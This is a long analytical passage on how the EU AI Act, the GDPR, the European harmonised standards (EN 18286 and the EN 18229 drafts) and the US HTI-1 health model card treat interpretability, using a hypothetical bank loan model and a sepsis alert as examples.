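Unlike most ISO, IEC and NIST texts, the AI Act sets requirements that a company can fail, and failure can lead to a fine. But it states them in general terms, and for a loan model it lets the provider judge its own compliance.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it does only minor work, such as preparing material for a human assessment. But the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exception never covers systems that profile people. Scoring someone's finances is profiling, so a bank's credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

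The simplest model might escape them anyway. The Act covers systems that infer how to generate outputs from their inputs, and recital 12, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles, excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. If the bank's staff chose the weights in the loan formula themselves, the formula probably isn't an AI system in the Act's sense. Suppose instead that software learned the weights from past loans, so that the Act applies. These provisions then bear most directly on interpretability:

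| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | A technical file showing that the system meets the requirements |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A design that lets deployers interpret outputs, and instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them interpret outputs correctly and overrule them |
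| Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A bank that builds its own loan model is both provider and deployer, and has all four duties.

### The technical file

The provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also assess the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the outputs, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

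For the loan formula, one line covers the general logic and the relevance of the parameters. For a neural network, "parameters" is ambiguous, and the Act doesn't define it. If it means the numbers learned in training, there may be millions of them, and no useful way to describe the relevance of each. If it means inputs such as income, the provider needs a method like SHAP, whose results depend on the reference group the provider chooses. Two providers could therefore describe the same network very differently and both claim to have complied.

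Annex IV also requires the provider to record any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. A provider that chose a more accurate network over a readable model could record that choice, and an assessor could then ask how much accuracy the network gained. This is close to the comparison that Rudin wants regulators to require, but the annex doesn't require the figures.

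The technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies. A bank that buys the model has no general right to see that documentation and must rely mainly on the instructions for use.

### What a loan officer must be able to do

The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. According to *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and maintenance. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

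Much of the information in the instructions could come from a model card. For example, the bank's hypothetical card reported that the formula would have refused 24% of reliable borrowers under 30, a figure that belongs under performance for particular groups. The main difference is that the Act requires the instructions to be correct, so a false figure in them would break the law, while one on a voluntary card may have no consequences.

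Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider can build measures for this into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

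The word "correctly" suggests a measurable result, and the Act's rules on risk management support this reading. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that a high-risk system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. The provider must test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Before a trial with loan officers, for example, it might decide that nine out of ten officers must be able to say what a score means, and that they must catch seven out of ten planted errors.

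If assessors read Article 9 this way, providers would have to test interpretability. But the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold, so it could set an easy test. It could also argue that some requirements can be checked by reviewing documents, without a trial with users.

### Whether Article 13 requires an understandable model

Providers must design and develop a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. It isn't clear from this wording whether deployers must be able to understand the model or only need enough information to use its output.

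The text gives good grounds for the weaker reading, under which information is enough. Deployers have to interpret the output, not the model, and the article requires only "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only where applicable, which would be odd if every system had to have that ability. Article 8 also requires providers to take the state of the art into account. No test can yet establish a neural network's actual reasons for a decision, so a duty to provide them would amount to a ban on neural networks in lending, which lawmakers would probably have stated plainly if they had wanted it.

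Supporters of the stronger reading can cite the same sentence, because it governs design and development and requires the system's operation to be transparent. The instructions have their own paragraphs, so the first paragraph would add nothing if good instructions were enough. The introduction to the Act also supports this reading. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, the transparency rules respond to the "opacity and complexity" of some systems, whose design should enable deployers to "understand how the AI system works".

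The recital supports the stronger reading most clearly, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to create duties that the articles lack. Article 13 does not require an inherently interpretable model. However, a provider that wrote a thorough manual without trying to design the system for interpretation would seem to ignore the article's first sentence.

The most plausible reading is therefore that the model can be opaque, but the provider must design the whole system, including any tools around the model, so that deployers can interpret its outputs. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, is compatible with this reading. It presents explainability techniques as one way to contribute to transparent operation and doesn't treat a readable model as the only way to comply.

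How much deployers need to understand depends on their duties, because Article 13 links the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in the next section of the Act. The deployer's duties there include human oversight. Suppose the applicant who scored 8 has just moved to a better-paid job. According to the instructions, 30% of past borrowers with that score failed to repay (an invented figure). The officer can interpret and use the score, which satisfies the weaker reading. But an officer who doesn't know that low income lowered the score can't tell whether the new salary is a reason to overrule it.

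With the formula, the officer can work this out by hand. If the system is a network, the provider could add a screen on which the officer enters the new salary and sees the new score. The officer could then oversee this decision properly, even though nobody would understand the network any better. Under the middle reading, a provider that left out such a tool would have to show that officers could oversee decisions properly without it.

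No court has yet decided between these readings, and Article 13 does not apply until December 2027.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Of these provisions, only Article 86 gives rights to the applicant. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 86*). If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

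In the loan case, the bank would have to tell her that her income and credit history led to the refusal, and whether the officer simply followed the score or weighed it against other evidence. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. That is a reasonable view of what "meaningful" should mean, but the article doesn't use those words.

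The supplier's duties do not fully match the bank's. Article 13 ties the required transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, but the duty to explain decisions to applicants is in a different chapter. A supplier could therefore argue that it has to help the loan officer but not the applicant. A bank that buys a model would be wise to settle this in the contract.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people subject to automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the older one.

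The EU's highest court explained what the older right requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit standing too low. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of the assessment. The court that had to enforce that decision asked the EU court what Dun & Bradstreet must do in practice.

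*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, summarises the answer. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

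A suitable explanation for the loan applicant might read: "We recorded your income as 3 and your credit history as 2 years, which gave a score of 8. We lend above 10. With the same history, an income above 4 would have been enough." This gives her much more information than the single word "income", which could satisfy the US rule. It also lets her spot a wrong entry in her file.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, as the US rule on principal reasons does. A bank that used a neural network couldn't satisfy the ruling with a plausible account of a different procedure. It could accurately tell the applicant what would have changed the result, but describing how the network used her data would be harder.

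The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to refuse access. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. In some cases, the bank could therefore be allowed to keep its exact weights from the applicant. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

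Article 86 adds most to the GDPR where a person makes a decision with help from an AI system, because the GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. But the GDPR already covers some of these cases. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

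### Who checks a high-risk system

*Article 43* of the Act assigns each system to an assessment procedure, mostly according to why it counts as high-risk:

| System | Who assesses it | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including credit | The provider | Its own quality management system and technical file |
| Biometric systems that fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | The same two things |
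| Biometric systems that don't | A notified body | The same two things, followed by surveillance |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | The product, plus the AI Act's requirements |

The provider of the loan model checks its own documentation against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider examines the model before it goes into use. The Act provides no certificate for such a system, so a bank that asks its supplier for one can expect either the declaration or a voluntary certificate that covers something else.

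Notified bodies have much stronger powers under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. They examine the provider's technical file and quality management system, and keep the latter under surveillance. They can also demand further tests or carry out their own. Once they have exhausted other reasonable means, they can request access to the trained model and its parameters. This white-box access would let an assessor, for example, scramble a network's weights to see whether its explanations change.

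Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise this design in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names. They object first that the high-risk status of AI systems in products depends on older product laws. A system that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws predate the AI Act and do not address the risks that AI adds.

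One worrying example is custom-made medical software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake could kill the patient. EU law on medical devices puts such software in its highest risk class. But it exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the software isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14 therefore don't apply, and its maker has no duty under the Act to help doctors interpret its outputs.

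Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that the product procedures suit AI. Some of these procedures check the product but not the organisation behind it, and a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or that nobody can interpret. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want assessors to examine how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and to return later to check whether it follows its own procedures. They note that the self-assessment route for listed uses includes no such surveillance. This matters because a company may not follow its own procedures, as in the allegation that Earnest ignored its policy on new lending criteria.

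The Act relies on product laws to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same device. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't justify leaving software that could kill a patient outside the requirements altogether.

Lawmakers have since addressed part of the criticism. The Commission had proposed adding an assessment of the quality management system to the product procedures, but dropping the rules on examining the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some systems could then pass without anyone assessing the system itself. The final text requires both the quality management assessment and the technical file examination, and adds surveillance. It doesn't close the gap for custom-made medical devices, and loan models are still self-assessed.

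### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These changes came in an amendment the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

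The rules for listed uses, including credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council explain that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems they needed. They also say that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. The point about standards is fair, since the first harmonised standard for the Act took effect only in October 2026.

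The delay makes it unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The delay covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave consumers that date before the amendment. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

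The bank can also cite Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The article makes an exception for the Act's prohibitions but not for the right to an explanation. The bank therefore seems to have the stronger case for now, so a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### What changed for smaller firms

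Small and medium-sized companies could already present their technical documentation in a simplified form. The amendment extends this option to small mid-caps, which are larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. The Commission has to produce the form, and notified bodies must accept it. Companies that use it still have to provide every element in Annex IV, so a small supplier of loan software can't leave out the general logic of its model. How much detail it must give will depend on the form.

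The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies, not only the very smallest, use a simplified quality management system. That system must still be rigorous enough to ensure that their AI systems comply with the Act.

Another change could matter more to a bank that adapts a general AI product to score loan applications and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The amendment specifies that the original supplier must give the bank adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank would then have to write a technical file about the model with no right to the supplier's help.

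Existing products get the most generous treatment. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one copy of its loan software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that buys such software in 2029 could lawfully receive a model with no technical file and no instructions that meet Article 13, while a competitor's newer product would need both. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change.

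## The European standards that will define compliance

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret the outputs, but it doesn't specify how well a loan officer, for example, must understand a score. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, and providers who follow them are presumed to conform with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts such a provider's compliance has to disprove it. The standards are therefore likely to determine what counts as an interpretable output in practice.

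### Three years of drafting

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. They gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, quality management and conformity assessment.

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft. The Commission reports that the officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together.

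The Commission had also ruled out adopting the existing international standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, because it concluded that the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose differ too much from the Act's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a supplier no presumption of conformity.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures they called exceptional and temporary, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that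 normally follows.

The drawback of skipping the vote is that JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group spotted a weak test of what loan officers understand, for example, JTC 21 could publish the test unchanged and fix it later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but then the time saved would be lost.

### EN 18286 and the provider's organisation

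EN 18286, on quality management, became the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and leaves out the customer expectations that ordinary quality standards include. Its requirements apply to the provider's organisation. They include three sets of documents:

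| Document | Readers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management documentation | Auditors, notified bodies and authorities | The provider's procedures, common to all its AI systems |
| Technical documentation | Auditors, notified bodies and authorities | Detailed evidence that one system complies |
| Instructions for use | Deployers, including people without technical training | How to use one system and its outputs |

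An auditor could find no fault with the first of these and still not know whether anyone can interpret the bank's loan model. But the draft does connect the procedures to each system. The provider must write verifiable requirements for the system's transparency and human oversight, and its test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. An auditor could ask to see the test results and the targets the bank set for its loan officers.

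But the draft doesn't specify target values, so the bank could still choose easy ones. Conformity with EN 18286 is therefore good evidence that a provider sets targets and tests against them, but weak evidence that the targets are adequate.

Two other requirements in the draft would help an auditor. The provider must be able to trace each version of a system to that version's instructions and technical documentation, which makes it harder to document one formula and run another. Where no cited standard covers a legal requirement, the provider must document its own solution and justify it with objective evidence. This currently applies to every provider for transparency and human oversight, because the standards on those subjects are unfinished.

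### Logging and transparency

JTC 21 is drafting those standards as parts of EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". Part 1 covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. The numbers have changed, so older references can be misleading. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 cites "prEN 18229-2" for testing accuracy, but that number now refers to the transparency part. The May 2026 draft of Part 1 also has the wrong number, 18226-1, in its page headers. Readers should check the title and date of the standard when a supplier claims to follow "18229-2".

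That draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts the events a system should log by their purpose. Some help people analyse hazardous situations, some indicate that the system may have changed substantially, and others help the provider or deployer monitor it in use. A sensible log for the loan model would include each applicant's inputs and score, the model version, and whether the officer overruled the score. An auditor who found an entry with income 3, history 2 and a score of 9 would know something was wrong, since the formula gives 8.

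A log preserves cases that an auditor can use to test an explanation of a neural network, though it can't make the network interpretable. It would also record when the bank retrained the network, but not whether the retraining was significant enough to end the exemption for older products.

Part 2 matters most for interpretability. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary from an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, describes Part 2's contents as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". The requirements are important because most ISO and IEC texts on the subject contain only guidance. But Part 2 is for providers in every sector, and IEEE 7001 shows that such general requirements can be reduced to checking that some feature exists.

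Part 2 could also settle, in practice, whether Article 13 requires a model that people can understand or only enough information to use its output. If Part 2 allows an opaque network with a good manual, an authority that favours the stronger reading would have to argue against a Commission-approved standard once the Commission cites Part 2. If Part 2 instead requires a tool that lets officers change an input and see the new score, most providers would probably build one without waiting for a court to decide whether Article 13 requires it.

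### Interpretation tools and automation bias in Part 3

The German standards body DIN published the draft of Part 3 in August 2026. DIN sells the text, but the table of contents of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free and lists three categories of oversight: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. At the bank, a senior officer doing a retrospective review might recheck a sample of last month's refusals. In an alert-triggered intervention, the system might pass an unusual application to an officer before deciding. Continuous monitoring suits a system that can cause harm within seconds, and probably makes little sense for loans.

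The clause on interpretation, whose title also mentions interpretation tools, has two subclauses, one on support for "designated persons" and one on their training material. At the bank, these would be the loan officers assigned to oversee the system. Support might consist of the repayment record for each score and a screen where the officer can change an input. Training could warn officers that the score does not account for a recent change of job.

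An assessor could check the screen by running the model on the same inputs and comparing the results. A tool that displayed SHAP values would be harder to assess, because the factor ranked as the main reason can change with the reference group. The applicant doesn't oversee the system, so any support under this clause will reach her only through the officer.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Part 3 separates awareness of this bias from testing for it. The difference matters for certification because a provider could cover awareness with an on-screen warning, which an assessor can confirm in a minute, while testing requires measuring what people do.

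For example, the bank could give officers 40 old applications, ten of them with deliberately wrong scores, and give a second group the same applications without scores. If the second group decided eight of those ten correctly and the first group only five, the wrong scores would have led to three more wrong decisions in ten. Jabbour's group compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI in a similar way. A standard that required such a test and set a pass mark would certify a property of the system in use.

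Part 3 probably won't set a test or a pass mark. Its clauses on awareness of the bias, testing for it and support for interpreting outputs all start on page 21, and the next main topic starts on page 22. That leaves little room for a test method, let alone pass marks for lending, hiring and policing. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, gets about two pages. Providers will therefore probably still choose the test and the pass mark, as they do under EN 18286.

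The next clause covers the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. An assessor can easily check these functions by overruling a score and seeing whether the decision changes, but an officer who doesn't understand the score has no good way to decide when to use them.

Part 3 also has a clause on oversight measures that the deployer carries out, with a heading on limits to residual risk. This could prevent the bad practice of a supplier selling an opaque network and writing in the manual that officers must review every score carefully.

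The last clause covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation. The loan model's instructions would presumably describe the interpretation tool, the training officers need and the measures left to the bank. Part 1 has the same two headings and EN 18286 sets its own requirements for both documents, so a provider will have to follow several standards when writing one manual. If the standards overlap or conflict, the bank's officers will struggle to use the manual.

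### Conformity assessment and the state of the drafts

Unlike the other standards, which cover what a provider must do, the draft framework prEN 18285 covers the conformity assessment itself. It could matter most for systems that providers assess themselves, including credit scoring, because in those cases no notified body can reject a lenient reading of "sufficiently transparent".

In December 2026, EN 18286 still appears to be the only one of these standards with legal effect:

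| Standard | Subject | What an assessment would mainly cover | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | The provider's procedures and records | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | What the system records | Draft, submitted for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | The system's design and the information for deployers | In development in October 2026 |
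| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Interpretation support, intervention functions and automation bias | Draft; German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | How to carry out the assessment | In development in October 2026 |

The Commission would still have to review and cite the other standards after they are published, which took three months for EN 18286. If Part 3 were published at the end of December 2026 and the review took as long, providers of credit-scoring systems would have about eight months to apply it before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

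For most products, the Commission can hire outside consultants to review standards, but for AI it uses its own staff. They will apply the consultants' checklist, which says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests should be reproducible, and that its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly meet the last criterion, because it covers the quality management system that the Act requires companies to have. But the criteria give the Commission grounds to send back Part 3 if it lets providers invent their own tests.

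### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The campaigners included these figures in questions that the European Commission (2025) answered in January 2025. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out its own questionnaire that March. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in its results.

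Both counts could be right, since a self-employed consultant who advises AI companies might count as industry in the first and as independent in the second. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the questionnaire results are on the committee's restricted online platform, which identifies each expert only by the national standards body that appointed them.

Influence also depends on more than headcounts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and conformity assessment. A trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The EU also gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work on all subjects. But the Commission's evaluation of the system found that slow procedures and high costs still hinder such groups.

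The campaigners want rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission objects that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose much of the technical expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to exclude these experts, but it is no reason to withhold the names of their employers and clients. A reader of Part 2 could reasonably want to know whether the experts who decided how transparent a credit model must be work for companies that sell such models.

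### Closed meetings and priced texts

CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents to outsiders, and under their code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal who else took part. When the campaigners asked the Commission for agendas, minutes and affiliations, it replied that the department in charge didn't receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on affiliations. But five officials in the unit that supervises the Act can log in to JTC 21's folders.

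The two standards bodies reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about this work, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But that newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

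Access to drafts at the enquiry stage depends on the country and the text. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft of Part 3, while the Greek standards body has posted the full draft of EN 18286 on its website. DIN's price is trivial for a bank but may deter a debt-advice charity from commenting on how loan officers should oversee credit scores.

The law on disclosure is clearer for standards the Commission has cited. In March 2024, in the *Public.Resource.Org* case, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which should now include EN 18286. But it argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

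The Commission goes further and maintains that, under that ruling, there can be no overriding public interest in disclosing minutes or agendas. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, reads the judgment more narrowly. The Court took no position on documents from the drafting process, so the question is still open. The commercial argument is also weaker for a list of members than for a draft, because CEN and CENELEC make their money from the standards themselves.

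### What the Ombudsman decided

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened an inquiry into the campaigners' complaint in September 2025 and closed it on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she concludes that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more.

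The European Ombudsman nonetheless encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Two days later her office announced the result in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline makes the outcome sound more like a defeat for the Commission than it was. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to act, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit.

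New legislation could achieve more. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe, lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the changes. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the new regulation will probably come too late to affect the first AI standards.

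### Who decides how much understanding is enough

The most fundamental criticism is that some of the choices in these standards are about values and rights rather than technical matters. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry, warned that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broader discretionary choices about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that lawmakers should not leave standards bodies to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and calls for laws detailed enough to limit those bodies' discretion.

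The two kinds of choice are hard to separate in the case of the loan model. Engineers and psychologists are the right people to design a test of how many wrong scores officers catch. But setting the pass mark at seven in ten means accepting that officers may miss three in ten, and some of those misses will lead to refusing people who would have repaid. Statistical expertise can't determine how many such refusals are acceptable.

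The Commission responds that it checks every standard against the Act before citing it, and that Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. These safeguards help against a bad numerical threshold, but they work less well if the standard contains none, because there is then nothing specific to object to. Lawmakers left the required level of understanding to the standards. If the standards leave it to providers, the bank will set its own threshold and benefit from making it lenient.

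The people the model might refuse have little say in that choice. Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights when it sets a system's purpose and when it validates the system. This is a recommendation, so a bank could meet every requirement in the draft without consulting any applicants.

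## The US health model card and the NIST draft templates

The United States had a compulsory model card for some medical AI while the EU was still drafting its standards. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. In July 2026 NIST published a draft template for documenting all kinds of AI models, which it hopes will become an international standard. The template is voluntary and calls for much less information than the health-record rule.

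### A model card inside a software certificate

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals rely on certified products to join some Medicare programmes. According to HHS (2023), 78% of office-based doctors and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

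The department announced a rule known as HTI-1 in December 2023. It covered predictive tools within certified software, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rule was meant to give users enough information to judge whether such a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC calls the 31 items "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that they had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link.

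The final rule, published by ONC (2024), sorts the attributes into nine groups. For a hypothetical sepsis alert, a clinician who opened the card might have seen this:

| Group | Attributes | Entry for the sepsis alert (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The record-software company built and funded the tool. It predicts the risk of sepsis within six hours, as a score from 0 to 100. |
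| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards. Informs the decision to test for sepsis. |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for children or intensive care. Less reliable after surgery. |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Learned from 200,000 adult stays at three city hospitals, with few rural patients. Uses age but not race. |
| Fairness process | 2 | The company compared missed cases by sex, age and race, and adjusted the model. |
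| External validation process | 4 | A university tested the tool on 20,000 stays at two other hospitals. |
| Performance | 5 | Caught 80% of sepsis cases in the company's own data and 60% at the other hospitals, with similar figures for men and women. No studies of its effect on deaths. |
| Monitoring | 4 | The company checks accuracy and fairness every six months. No results from this hospital yet. |
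| Updates | 2 | The company retrains the model yearly and corrects known problems every quarter. |

The gap between 80% and 60% is probably the most useful information on this card, because it shows that the tool may do worse on a hospital's own patients. However, the rule let a company mark results from outside hospitals as unavailable, and a careful buyer would treat missing results as a warning too.

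Real sepsis tools have had similar problems. A letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) cites an outside validation of a widely used sepsis model and a news report that the software company Epic overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism of faulty alarms.

### Whether the card covered interpretability

None of the 31 attributes required a company to describe how its tool turns a patient's data into a score, or to explain a particular alert. The closest requirement was to disclose whether the tool used demographic data, such as race or age, or data on social circumstances and health status. A nurse who saw a score of 85 could learn that the tool uses age, but not whether age or falling blood pressure had raised this patient's score.

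The card did help clinicians understand what an output meant. The nurse could learn from it that a score of 85 was a prediction about the next six hours and that the tool missed many cases, so a low score was no reason to ignore a patient who looked ill.

ONC used "interpretability" in an unusual way. According to the California Department of Justice, it described explainability or interpretability as developers' ability to explain in plain language how their models are intended to be used. The card did cover intended use, but that does not explain how a model works.

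HTI-1 also required companies to manage the risks of their predictive tools. They had to analyse eight characteristics, including intelligibility, and publish a summary of their practices. This came closer to interpretability than any line on the card, but it applied to the company's procedures and did not require users to pass any test.

The certificate therefore covered a document and a procedure. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a sepsis alert that caught only one case in ten could have appeared in certified software if its card disclosed the figure. The California Department of Justice describes certification as "a marker of trustworthiness" that leads more buyers to adopt a product. Some of those buyers may have assumed that someone had checked the AI itself.

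### Why ONC removed the card

In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, cuts 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back, but ONC still removed the model card as proposed, eliminating both the source attributes and the risk management requirement.

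The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), first gives political reasons. HTI-1 had cited two executive orders by President Biden that President Trump later revoked, and a new order required agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI. The proposal then argues that the card was not working. Software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. ONC had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed any attribute, or that the card had led any hospital to drop a deficient algorithm.

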